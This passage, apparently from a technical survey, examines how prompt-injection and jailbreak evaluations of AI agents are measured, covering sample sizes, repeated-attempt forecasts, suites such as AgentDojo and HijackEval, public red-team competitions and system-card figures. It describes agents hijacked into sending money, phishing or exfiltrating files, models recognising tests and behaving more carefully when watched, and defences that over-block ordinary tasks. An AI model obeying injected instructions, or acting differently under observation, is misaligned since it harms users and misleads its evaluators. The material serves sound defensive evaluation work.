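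A single successful attack can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on which rates are compared. With the same 520 prompts, one success is about 1.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.1 per cent as at 0.05 per cent, so it moves the odds slightly more than a clean result would. But one success in 520 favours 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent about five attacks should have succeeded. A single success that other people can reproduce also proves that the attack is possible, and no number of failed attempts can disprove that.

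The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for three uses of a clean result.

| What the clean result should achieve | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 0.1% | Failure rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of missing this failure rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Be 10 times as likely at half this failure rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Be 100 times as likely at half this failure rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

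The choice of row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who initially considers the two rates equally likely, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should require the last row. If nobody can run more than 100,000 tests, then for any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a result with no failures can't even double the odds in favour of half that rate over the full rate. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

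Kaur assumed these failure rates rather than measuring them. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The sample sizes also assume independent tests and a fixed rule for counting successes. Independence is the assumption that tests of language models most often break.

### Prompts that share a template

Many test sets contain several versions of the same prompt. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

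$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts if $\rho$ is 0, and the number of templates if $\rho$ is 1, because then all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together.

Suppose a test has 520 prompts, ten from each of 52 templates, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The denominator is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. If no injection succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 1.1 per cent instead of 0.57. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, and recommends publishing both the exact bound for the full count and a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

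Even a weak correlation can matter a lot when the groups are large. In the public competition described earlier, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, or nearly 590 each. If the correlation between one person's attempts were only 0.01, the formula would reduce the effective number of attempts by a factor of almost 7. AgentDojo's results may also be correlated, because two of its pairs can share an attacker's instruction or a user's task.

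Researchers can measure how much repeated attempts depend on each other. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports a dispersion ratio of 1.24 for repeated attempts on its very small Qwen model. A ratio of 1 would mean the attempts were independent, so the correlation is fairly mild. But the study had only 24 responses for each combination of attack level and guardrail, which gives those success rates margins of error of about ±20 percentage points.

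### What counts as one trial

Tests of language models often have more than one unit that could be counted as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

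The choice matters even more with an adaptive attacker, whose attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains. A second trial must use a different person or random seed and no notes from the first.

For example, the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. By this rule, this counts as at most 80 trials, not 64,000. If every search had failed, the upper bound would have been about 3.7 per cent of scenarios. A tester who counted queries would have put the bound at 0.005 per cent and overstated the model's security.

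A failed campaign may be stronger evidence that a model's risk is acceptable than thousands of failed fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a model with an unacceptable level of risk and 10 per cent of the time against one with an acceptable level. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts would all have to fail to give equally strong evidence, if they succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time on the unacceptable model and half as often on the acceptable one.

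Now suppose a stronger attack also succeeds against the acceptable model 85 per cent of the time. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely with the acceptable model as with the other model, and five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one failed campaign was before. A success is even less informative, since it is 85 per cent likely with the acceptable model and 90 per cent likely with the other. If both chances were 90 per cent, neither result would help to tell the models apart.

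A high success rate doesn't make an attack useful for comparing models. The search attack succeeded in every scenario on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B without added defences. This showed that both could be hijacked, which was what Nasr and colleagues wanted to know, but not which was more resistant. To rank them, a tester would have to use a weaker attack or a smaller budget, so that their success rates differed.

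Kaur's chances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrations, and real values are hard to obtain. Estimating $q_1$ requires a reference model that testers know to be vulnerable. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none publish how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a model that testers know to be acceptable. If the model under test detects the test and behaves more carefully, estimates from the reference model will overstate how informative the attack is.

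### Predicting the result of more attempts

A tester may be able to make only 100 attempts per goal, while a real attacker could make thousands. Estimating the chance of success for each goal and then applying the formula for repeated attempts makes any goal with no successes in 100 attempts look impossible. But if a goal has a 0.2 per cent chance of success per attempt, all 100 attempts would fail about 82 per cent of the time, and an attacker making 1,000 attempts would still achieve it about 86 per cent of the time.

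Feng and colleagues avoid this error by fitting the beta distribution described earlier to the success counts of all the goals at once. Goals with no successes then contribute to the estimate of how many hard goals there are, instead of getting a chance of zero. Their preferred formula starts from the rate measured after $n$ attempts and extends it to $N$:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

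The exponent $a$ comes from the fitted distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is then $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 84 per cent.

Tests of the method covered 159 harmful requests, three jailbreak attacks, two models and two judges. For an attack that makes random changes to the text, the true success rate on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts was 92.6 per cent. Using 100 attempts per request, the simple approach predicted 77.2 per cent and the new method predicted 89.4 per cent. The new method's largest error, about 6 percentage points, came from the same attack and model with the other judge. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a 95 per cent success rate. In three examples it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

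This formula always approaches 100 per cent as the attempts increase, so it fails if some goals are impossible. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter for the share of such goals. They can realistically occur with agents, since an agent with no email tool can't send email however many injections it receives. But an impossible goal is hard to distinguish from a very difficult one in a small test. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

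Earlier work often drew a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic scales and extended it to larger numbers of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this can predict success rates above 100 per cent. One problem is that the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent and don't have equal margins of error. Another is that the early points mostly reflect the easy goals. Suppose the share of goals not yet achieved after $k$ attempts is $0.8/k + 0.1/k^{0.1}$. It falls from 90 per cent after one attempt to 16 per cent after ten. Extending that trend gives 0.5 per cent after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is about 5 per cent, because the hard goals, represented by the second term, are achieved much more slowly.

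Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution to the counts, and they make more attempts at the goals with the fewest successes, since those goals largely determine the success rate when many attempts are allowed. They checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem on harmful requests, mathematics and programming tasks, and came closer to the true rates than the older methods. They exclude adaptive attacks, where the first 100 attempts may not predict the next 900.

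Another kind of forecast concerns many different prompts instead of many attempts at the same goals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's chance $p$ of producing the unwanted behaviour and convert it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They then fit a straight line, for the ten highest-scoring prompts, between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst prompt in a larger set. The approach relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

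To see what the line implies, suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 should have $-\ln p$ of about 3.89, or a chance of about 2 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have missed the problem.

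Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but much too rough to compare two similar models. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information. The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest. They assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the prompts of an attacker who adapts would break this assumption.

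The method needs estimates of very small chances, and these can take thousands of responses per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the copy:

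$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is one of $k$ sampled responses, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original model counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 were enough to estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000. Making the copy requires changing the model's internal values, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use this method.

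Angell and colleagues also used ordinary sampling to show how much testing only one response per request can miss. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of 313 plain requests. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. Over so many responses, even a very low false positive rate in the judge could inflate these shares.

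## Test suites and scores for comparing models

Before choosing a sample size or making a forecast, researchers must decide which tasks, goals and attacks to test. A test suite fixes many of these choices, so that different researchers can test different models under the same conditions. The main suites all fix the users' tasks, the attacker's goals and the rule for success. Some also fix the attacks, while others let testers design new attacks for each model.

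### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates the applications an office assistant might use. Within each of its four environments, it pairs every user task with every attacker's goal.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
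| Travel bookings | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The suite has since grown to the 949 pairs mentioned earlier, so a report should state which version it used. The overall score also depends on the mix of environments. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92 per cent of the time in Slack, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return, but only a sixth of the original pairs come from Slack.

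Each environment has marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the software inserts the trigger there. The agent then works on the user's task, choosing its own tool calls, with up to 18 calls for the longest tasks. Afterwards, a short program checks what changed, for example whether the agent sent money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

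AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack can reveal a failure that the other two measures miss. Suppose an email assistant stops work whenever it finds a suspicious message. Its benign utility could be perfect and its targeted attack success rate zero, but its utility under attack would also be zero, because anyone could stop it from working by sending the user a suspicious email.

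As in the WASP tests, a low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. In the original AgentDojo tests, more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably for this reason. One attacker's goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the recorded success rate was zero. Hofer and colleagues note that AgentDojo can test whether an agent is capable of each attacker's goal by giving it the goal as an ordinary request.

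### OpenPromptInjection

OpenPromptInjection, the platform that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) released with *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tests a model without giving it any tools. It has seven language tasks: spam detection, hate speech detection, sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, correcting grammar and summarising. Any of them can be the user's task or the attacker's, which gives 49 combinations. In one, the user wants a summary of an article in which the attacker has planted a message and an instruction to classify that message as spam or not spam.

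Jia and colleagues score attacks on these tasks with what they call the attack success value:

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T} \mathcal{U}\big(f(p_t \,\|\, z \,\|\, p_e),\; r_e\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p_t$ the user's instruction and data, $p_e$ the attacker's instruction and data, and $z$ any text the attacker adds between them. The symbol $\|$ joins texts together. The correct answer to the attacker's task is $r_e$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the usual score for that kind of task, such as accuracy for spam detection or word overlap with a reference summary. The sum runs over the set $T$ of test cases, and $|T|$ is their number. Jia and colleagues leave out cases where both tasks have the same correct answer, because a model that ignored the injection would seem to have followed it. They measure usefulness by applying the same scores to ordinary tasks with known answers.

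A model's skill at the attacker's task limits its attack success value. If a model classifies spam correctly 60 per cent of the time when asked directly, it can score only about 0.6 even if an attacker hijacks it every time. A model with 95 per cent accuracy, hijacked just as often, would score about 0.95 and look much more vulnerable. Reporting how each model scores on the attacker's tasks when asked directly would show this limit.

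Researchers who use the same tasks don't always use the same rule for success. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) leaves out combinations of a task with itself, which reduces the number of combinations from 49 to 42. It counts an attack as successful if either of two keywords for the attacker's task appears in the reply. If a hijacked model gives the wrong verdict on the spam message, the attack succeeds under this rule but scores zero under Jia and colleagues' formula. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests with long documents, also runs its tasks without any injection. In its paper-review task, the model still met the attacker's goal 3 per cent of the time.

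### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests how easily outsiders can hijack AI agents. For its January 2025 technical blog post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI ran AgentDojo on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed several bugs in the suite and added more serious attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

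The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded against this model 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had a red team develop new attacks against the model using a random selection of the Workspace user tasks. CAISI measured these attacks on Workspace tasks it had held back. The best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time, so the increase didn't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. CAISI doesn't report how they performed on other models, so part of the increase may reflect better attacks in general rather than a fit to this model's weaknesses.

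CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five goals, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. It rose no further because some attacks almost never worked, even when repeated.

Even the average for a single attempt hides differences that matter to a developer. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was very harmful and often succeeded, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often. When every goal has equal weight, the harmless email counts as much as the ransom demand, so CAISI recommends reporting each goal's rate as well as the average.

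### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has hosted two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents without knowing which model each one used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, held in March and April 2025, which included both direct and indirect injections. Dziemian and colleagues analysed the later one, which was limited to indirect injections.

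| | 2025 competition | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks kept for later tests | 4,700 | 2,679 |

The similar shares of successful attempts don't mean that the two groups of agents were equally secure, because the models, goals and rules all differed. Even within one competition, the success rate depends on how it is calculated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives average success rates of 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, 5.7 per cent for direct ones and 12.7 per cent overall. These are much higher than the 3.4 per cent of attempts that succeeded, so they must use a different denominator or weighting. In the later competition, participants could try an attack and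 read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all tries but 12.8 per cent of submissions. The lower rate treats unsubmitted tries as failures, although nobody judged them.

Of Dziemian and colleagues' 41 scenarios, 18 use agents that call tools, 15 use coding agents and 8 use agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scores how well the agent's reply hides it. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images, so they were not tested on the computer scenarios. This matters for the overall ranking because attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time in those scenarios and 8.9 per cent of the time in the tool-calling ones. A fairer comparison with the three untested models would leave out the computer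 scenarios.

Participants also chose which models to attack, and for how long. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, though, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had practiced for weeks, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

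After each competition, the organisers selected successful attacks and tried them on other models. In the 2025 set, a single attack made models break their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attacks did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Attacks transferred much better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way round. In the later study, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, though this is a small sample and some of the attacks may be near-copies of each other. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome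 strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

### The same attacks for every model, or tailored ones

Using the same attacks on every model takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and lets a tester hold many conditions constant. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, tests 13 models from six providers on the same four AgentDojo environments, with the same temperature and scoring. But, like any static test, a shared set of attacks favours a model whose developer trained it on those attacks.

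The strength of the same attack text can vary from model to model. Debenedetti and colleagues' usual trigger addresses the model and the user by name. On GPT-4o it succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time with both names correct, 45.8 per cent with neither name, and only 23.7 per cent when it addressed the model as Claude. A tester who sent every model a trigger written for GPT-4o would therefore make the other models look safer than they are.

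The choice of shared attacks can also change the ranking. When participants tailored their attacks during the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model by a wide margin. On the shared set of 2,679 attacks, it failed 45 per cent of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL 235B (53 per cent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent).

Most attacks in that set were ones that had succeeded against vulnerable models, so the set favours resistant models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5 per cent of the set, or about 67 attacks. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against it worked again at least half the time, so they account for at least 22 of those failures, despite making up less than 2 per cent of the set. Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a considerably higher failure rate on a set with more attacks of that kind. Newer models also have an advantage, because none of the attacks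 were chosen for having succeeded against them. This may explain some of the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition and failed 16 per cent of the time.

Tailoring attacks to each model removes these advantages, but the result then depends on how much effort goes into attacking each one. If a red team spends a month on one model and a day on another, the difference in success rates could reflect the extra time. Allowing the same number of tries against each model helps, though an automated attacker may still be better at attacking some models than others.

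CAISI now uses both approaches. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, introduces a private test called HijackEval. The test simulates an office, with four attacker goals and three places to plant the trigger: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each combination of model, goal and place, CAISI tries 31 public attacks on a development set, then runs only the most successful one on a separate test set. All models face the same 31 attacks in development, but each is scored on the ones that worked best against it.

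The separate test set matters because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5 per cent, and a tester runs all of them on the same 100 scenarios. If the results are independent, the best attack will on average succeed in about 10 scenarios, which is twice its true rate. Running that attack on new scenarios brings the expected rate back to 5 per cent.

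In the tailored part, an automated red team searches for attacks on each model separately. CAISI plots the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried, and shows the median and spread of five independent searches. Readers can compare models at the same number of attacks and see how much the results depend on luck in a single search. The resources these searches require limit how much they can cover, and CAISI used only one goal and one place for the trigger.

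The results for GLM-5.2 show why both parts are useful. None of the public attacks hijacked it, but the automated search needed fewer attempts against it than against the closed American models. However, CAISI tested the American models with the external safeguards their developers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The results may therefore compare an American model plus its filters with a Chinese model alone. That comparison is useful to a company choosing between these products, but it can't show which developer trained its model better.

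A ranking is more convincing if it holds under both approaches. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, the Claude models were the most resistant group both in the competition and on the shared attacks. The order of the most vulnerable models changed between the two, so the evidence for ranking them is much weaker.

### Composite scores

Some researchers combine several measures into one score. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat*, did this for four models, using 500 ordinary prompts and four injected versions of each. Their Resilience Degradation Index (RDI) measures how much worse a model does its task when an injection is present:

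$$\text{RDI} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{inj}}(i)}{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}$$

$P_{\text{clean}}(i)$ is the quality of the model's answer to prompt $i$ without an injection, $P_{\text{inj}}(i)$ is its quality with one, and $n$ is the number of prompts. Higher values are worse. A prompt whose quality falls from 0.8 to 0.4 contributes $0.8 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.55. If quality falls to 0.08 instead, the prompt contributes 1.84, and every further tenfold drop adds another 1.84.

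If quality falls to zero, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. As quality approaches zero, a prompt's contribution grows without limit, so one prompt can outweigh all the others. Zeros are common because Ganiuly and Smaiyl score question answering by exact match and code by whether it passes its tests, so each answer gets 1 or 0. Any question that a model answers correctly without the injection and wrongly with it makes the index undefined. A question it gets wrong without the injection causes a division by zero.

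A tester could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. For an answer whose score drops from 1 to 0, using 0.01 gives a contribution of 4.6, while 0.0001 gives 9.2. Averaging the scores before taking the logarithm would also avoid most zeros, but that is a different formula. Ganiuly and Smaiyl report finite values without describing either adjustment. In words, they describe the index as a relative drop in performance. The ordinary relative drop, $(P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{inj}})/P_{\text{clean}}$, equals 1 when $P_{\text{inj}}$ is zero, so it needs no such adjustment.

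Even with that correction, the index would measure lost quality, which can differ from hijacking. If the email assistant summarises all three messages perfectly and then recommends the café, the attacker has succeeded, but the index is close to zero because the quality of the summary has barely changed. If the assistant instead refuses to summarise anything, quality falls to zero although nobody has hijacked the assistant.

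The other two measures have similar problems. The Safety Compliance Coefficient (SCC) scores each safe answer by the model's confidence in it and each unsafe answer as zero, then averages the scores. Recommending a café is harmless in itself, so it would probably count as safe. Because the SCC also depends on confidence, a model that is always safe with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.70, which is lower than the 0.71 for a model that is unsafe a quarter of the time but has a confidence of 0.95 in its safe answers. The Instructional Integrity Metric (IIM) compares the embeddings of a model's answers with and without the injection. One extra sentence about a café would barely change the embedding of a long summary.

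The final score is a weighted average of the three:

$$\text{URS} = \alpha(1-\text{RDI}) + \beta\,\text{SCC} + \gamma\,\text{IIM}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

| Model | 1 − RDI | SCC | IIM | Reported URS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.862 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.781 | 0.736 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.721 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.701 |

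Every reported URS is lower than its lowest component, which is impossible for a weighted average unless a weight is negative. Ganiuly and Smaiyl say they chose the weights empirically but don't give them, so nobody can recalculate the scores. The abstract and results also give different figures for GPT-4. The scores are therefore unreliable, though GPT-4's place in the ranking doesn't depend on the weights because it comes first on all three components.

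Even a correctly calculated composite score would not show whether a model was easy to hijack or just performed its tasks badly under attack. AgentDojo's utility under attack also combines two criteria, but it applies both to each run. The agent must finish the user's task and do nothing the attacker wanted. The score is the share of runs that meet both criteria, so it is easy to interpret and needs no weights.

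### How public tests age

AgentDojo's tasks and standard triggers have been public since 2024, so any developer can train on them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that models increasingly resist known static attacks, which makes it harder to measure differences between models. New competitions help because participants look for attacks that still work.

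Organisers can slow this ageing by keeping attacks secret. The organisers of the 2025 competition planned a private leaderboard with regular updates. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. They plan to add new attacks every quarter. However, they also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it improve its defences. Later models from those developers may therefore do better on the shared set than models from companies that never saw the data.

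Keeping a test suite secret makes its errors harder to find. CAISI could correct AgentDojo's bugs because the code was public, but outsiders can't check HijackEval in the same way. A reasonable compromise is to publish the environment and the scoring program, and keep the attacks and some of the tasks private.

### Usefulness lost to over-blocking

A test suite whose ordinary tasks are too easy can give a high score to a defence that blocks too much. AgentDojo runs every user task without an attack, so it does measure how much a filter's false alarms reduce the agent's success on those tasks. But many of its tasks suit Tool Filter, the defence that limits an agent to tools chosen in advance. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, Tool Filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, largely because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals require sending or changing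 something. In 17 per cent of the pairs of user task and attack, both need the same tools, so Tool Filter can't help.

As the early version of DataFilter showed, a defence that removes every instruction from outside text also removes some that the user's task needs. AgentDyn, a newer suite described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks that require the agent to revise its plan. Results from a suite with few tasks of this kind will underestimate how much a strict defence interferes with the user's task.

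Jia and colleagues also object to reporting only the AUC for filters. The AUC is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A filter can rank texts well and still have a badly placed threshold. If every harmless text scores between 0.6 and 0.7, every attack scores above 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the AUC is a perfect 1, but the filter blocks everything. The false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use would show this.

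### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Test suites contain many clues, such as invented companies, the same inbox in every run, and tasks that the model may have seen in training. Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 20 per cent, but one never recognises the test, while the other recognises it in 60 per cent of runs and always resists the attack in those runs. If recognition is unrelated to how difficult the attack is, the second model's measured rate will be $0.4 \times 20$, or 8 per cent. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

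A model's recognition that it is being tested could also raise the measured success rate of attacks. If the model concludes that the bank account is imaginary, it might make a transfer it would refuse to make with real money. Testers therefore can't assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one.

More realistic scenarios should give models fewer clues that they are being tested. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios from real software projects and records of real coding sessions. Of the three settings, attacks succeeded least often in this one, at 2.51 per cent, compared with 4.82 per cent for agents with tools. The researchers suggest that the realistic material may resemble what the models saw in safety training. The goals and attacks also differed between settings, so the comparison can't show whether recognising the test played a part.

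A more direct check is to run the same pairs twice, once with the suite's usual details and once with new names, addresses and documents. If the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the model is responding to details that should not matter, but it may have memorised the tasks rather than recognised a test. Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare success rates in runs with and without them. This misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. Crude attacks may also prompt such remarks more often, so a lower success rate in those runs wouldn't prove that recognition caused it.

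## What published figures and incidents show about models in use

Most figures on prompt injection for new models come from the developers' own system cards, published at release. The developer usually chooses the attacker, the goals and the unit of counting.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, covers what was then the company's most capable widely released model. When OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones. OpenAI averages these figures over single queries to the defended model, so the attack success rates are 0.01 and 0.21 per cent per query. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests from its system cards because recent models resist nearly everything in them.

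The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of the indirect attacks, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports as an attack success rate of 3.77 per cent. The rates were slightly lower for the cheaper models in that family, at 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. Those models may be better at resisting attacks, or less able to finish the attacker's task. The article adds that these rates are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

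Press reports also put the resistance of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, at 99.99 per cent for direct injection and 97.13 per cent for indirect injection. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍), attributes the results to OpenAI's system card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, traces the indirect-injection figure to a blog's analysis of the card. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figures are weaker evidence than those OpenAI published for Astra. Cross also treats the 2.86-point difference between the figures as the gap that attackers will use, but the two tests differ in their goals and attacks.

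OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, as it had GPT-5.6 Sol, so the low rates partly reflect that training. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data, but it describes no such precaution for the injection tests.

The same card includes a test that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, the company behind the public competitions described earlier. The test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's arenas of early 2026, aimed at agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With its safeguards on, Astra had an estimated attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

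Some of the distance between 0.21 and 8.5 per cent comes from the 15 attempts. If the attempts are independent and every scenario is equally difficult, a rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts corresponds to a single-attempt rate of

$$1-(1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.6\%$$

If some scenarios are easier than others, the average single-attempt success rate must be higher than this rate. Gray Swan's attacks therefore succeeded against Astra nearly three times as often per attempt as GPT-Red's, or more, even though Gray Swan's attacks were old and Astra's safeguards were on.

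Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also looks smaller on Gray Swan's attacks, where the success rate fell about threefold, than on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, where it fell about 18-fold. We'd expect this if part of Astra's resistance is specific to the attacker it trained against. But the tests differ in other ways too, and a success rate over many attempts can fall more slowly than a single-attempt rate when a few scenarios remain easy to attack.

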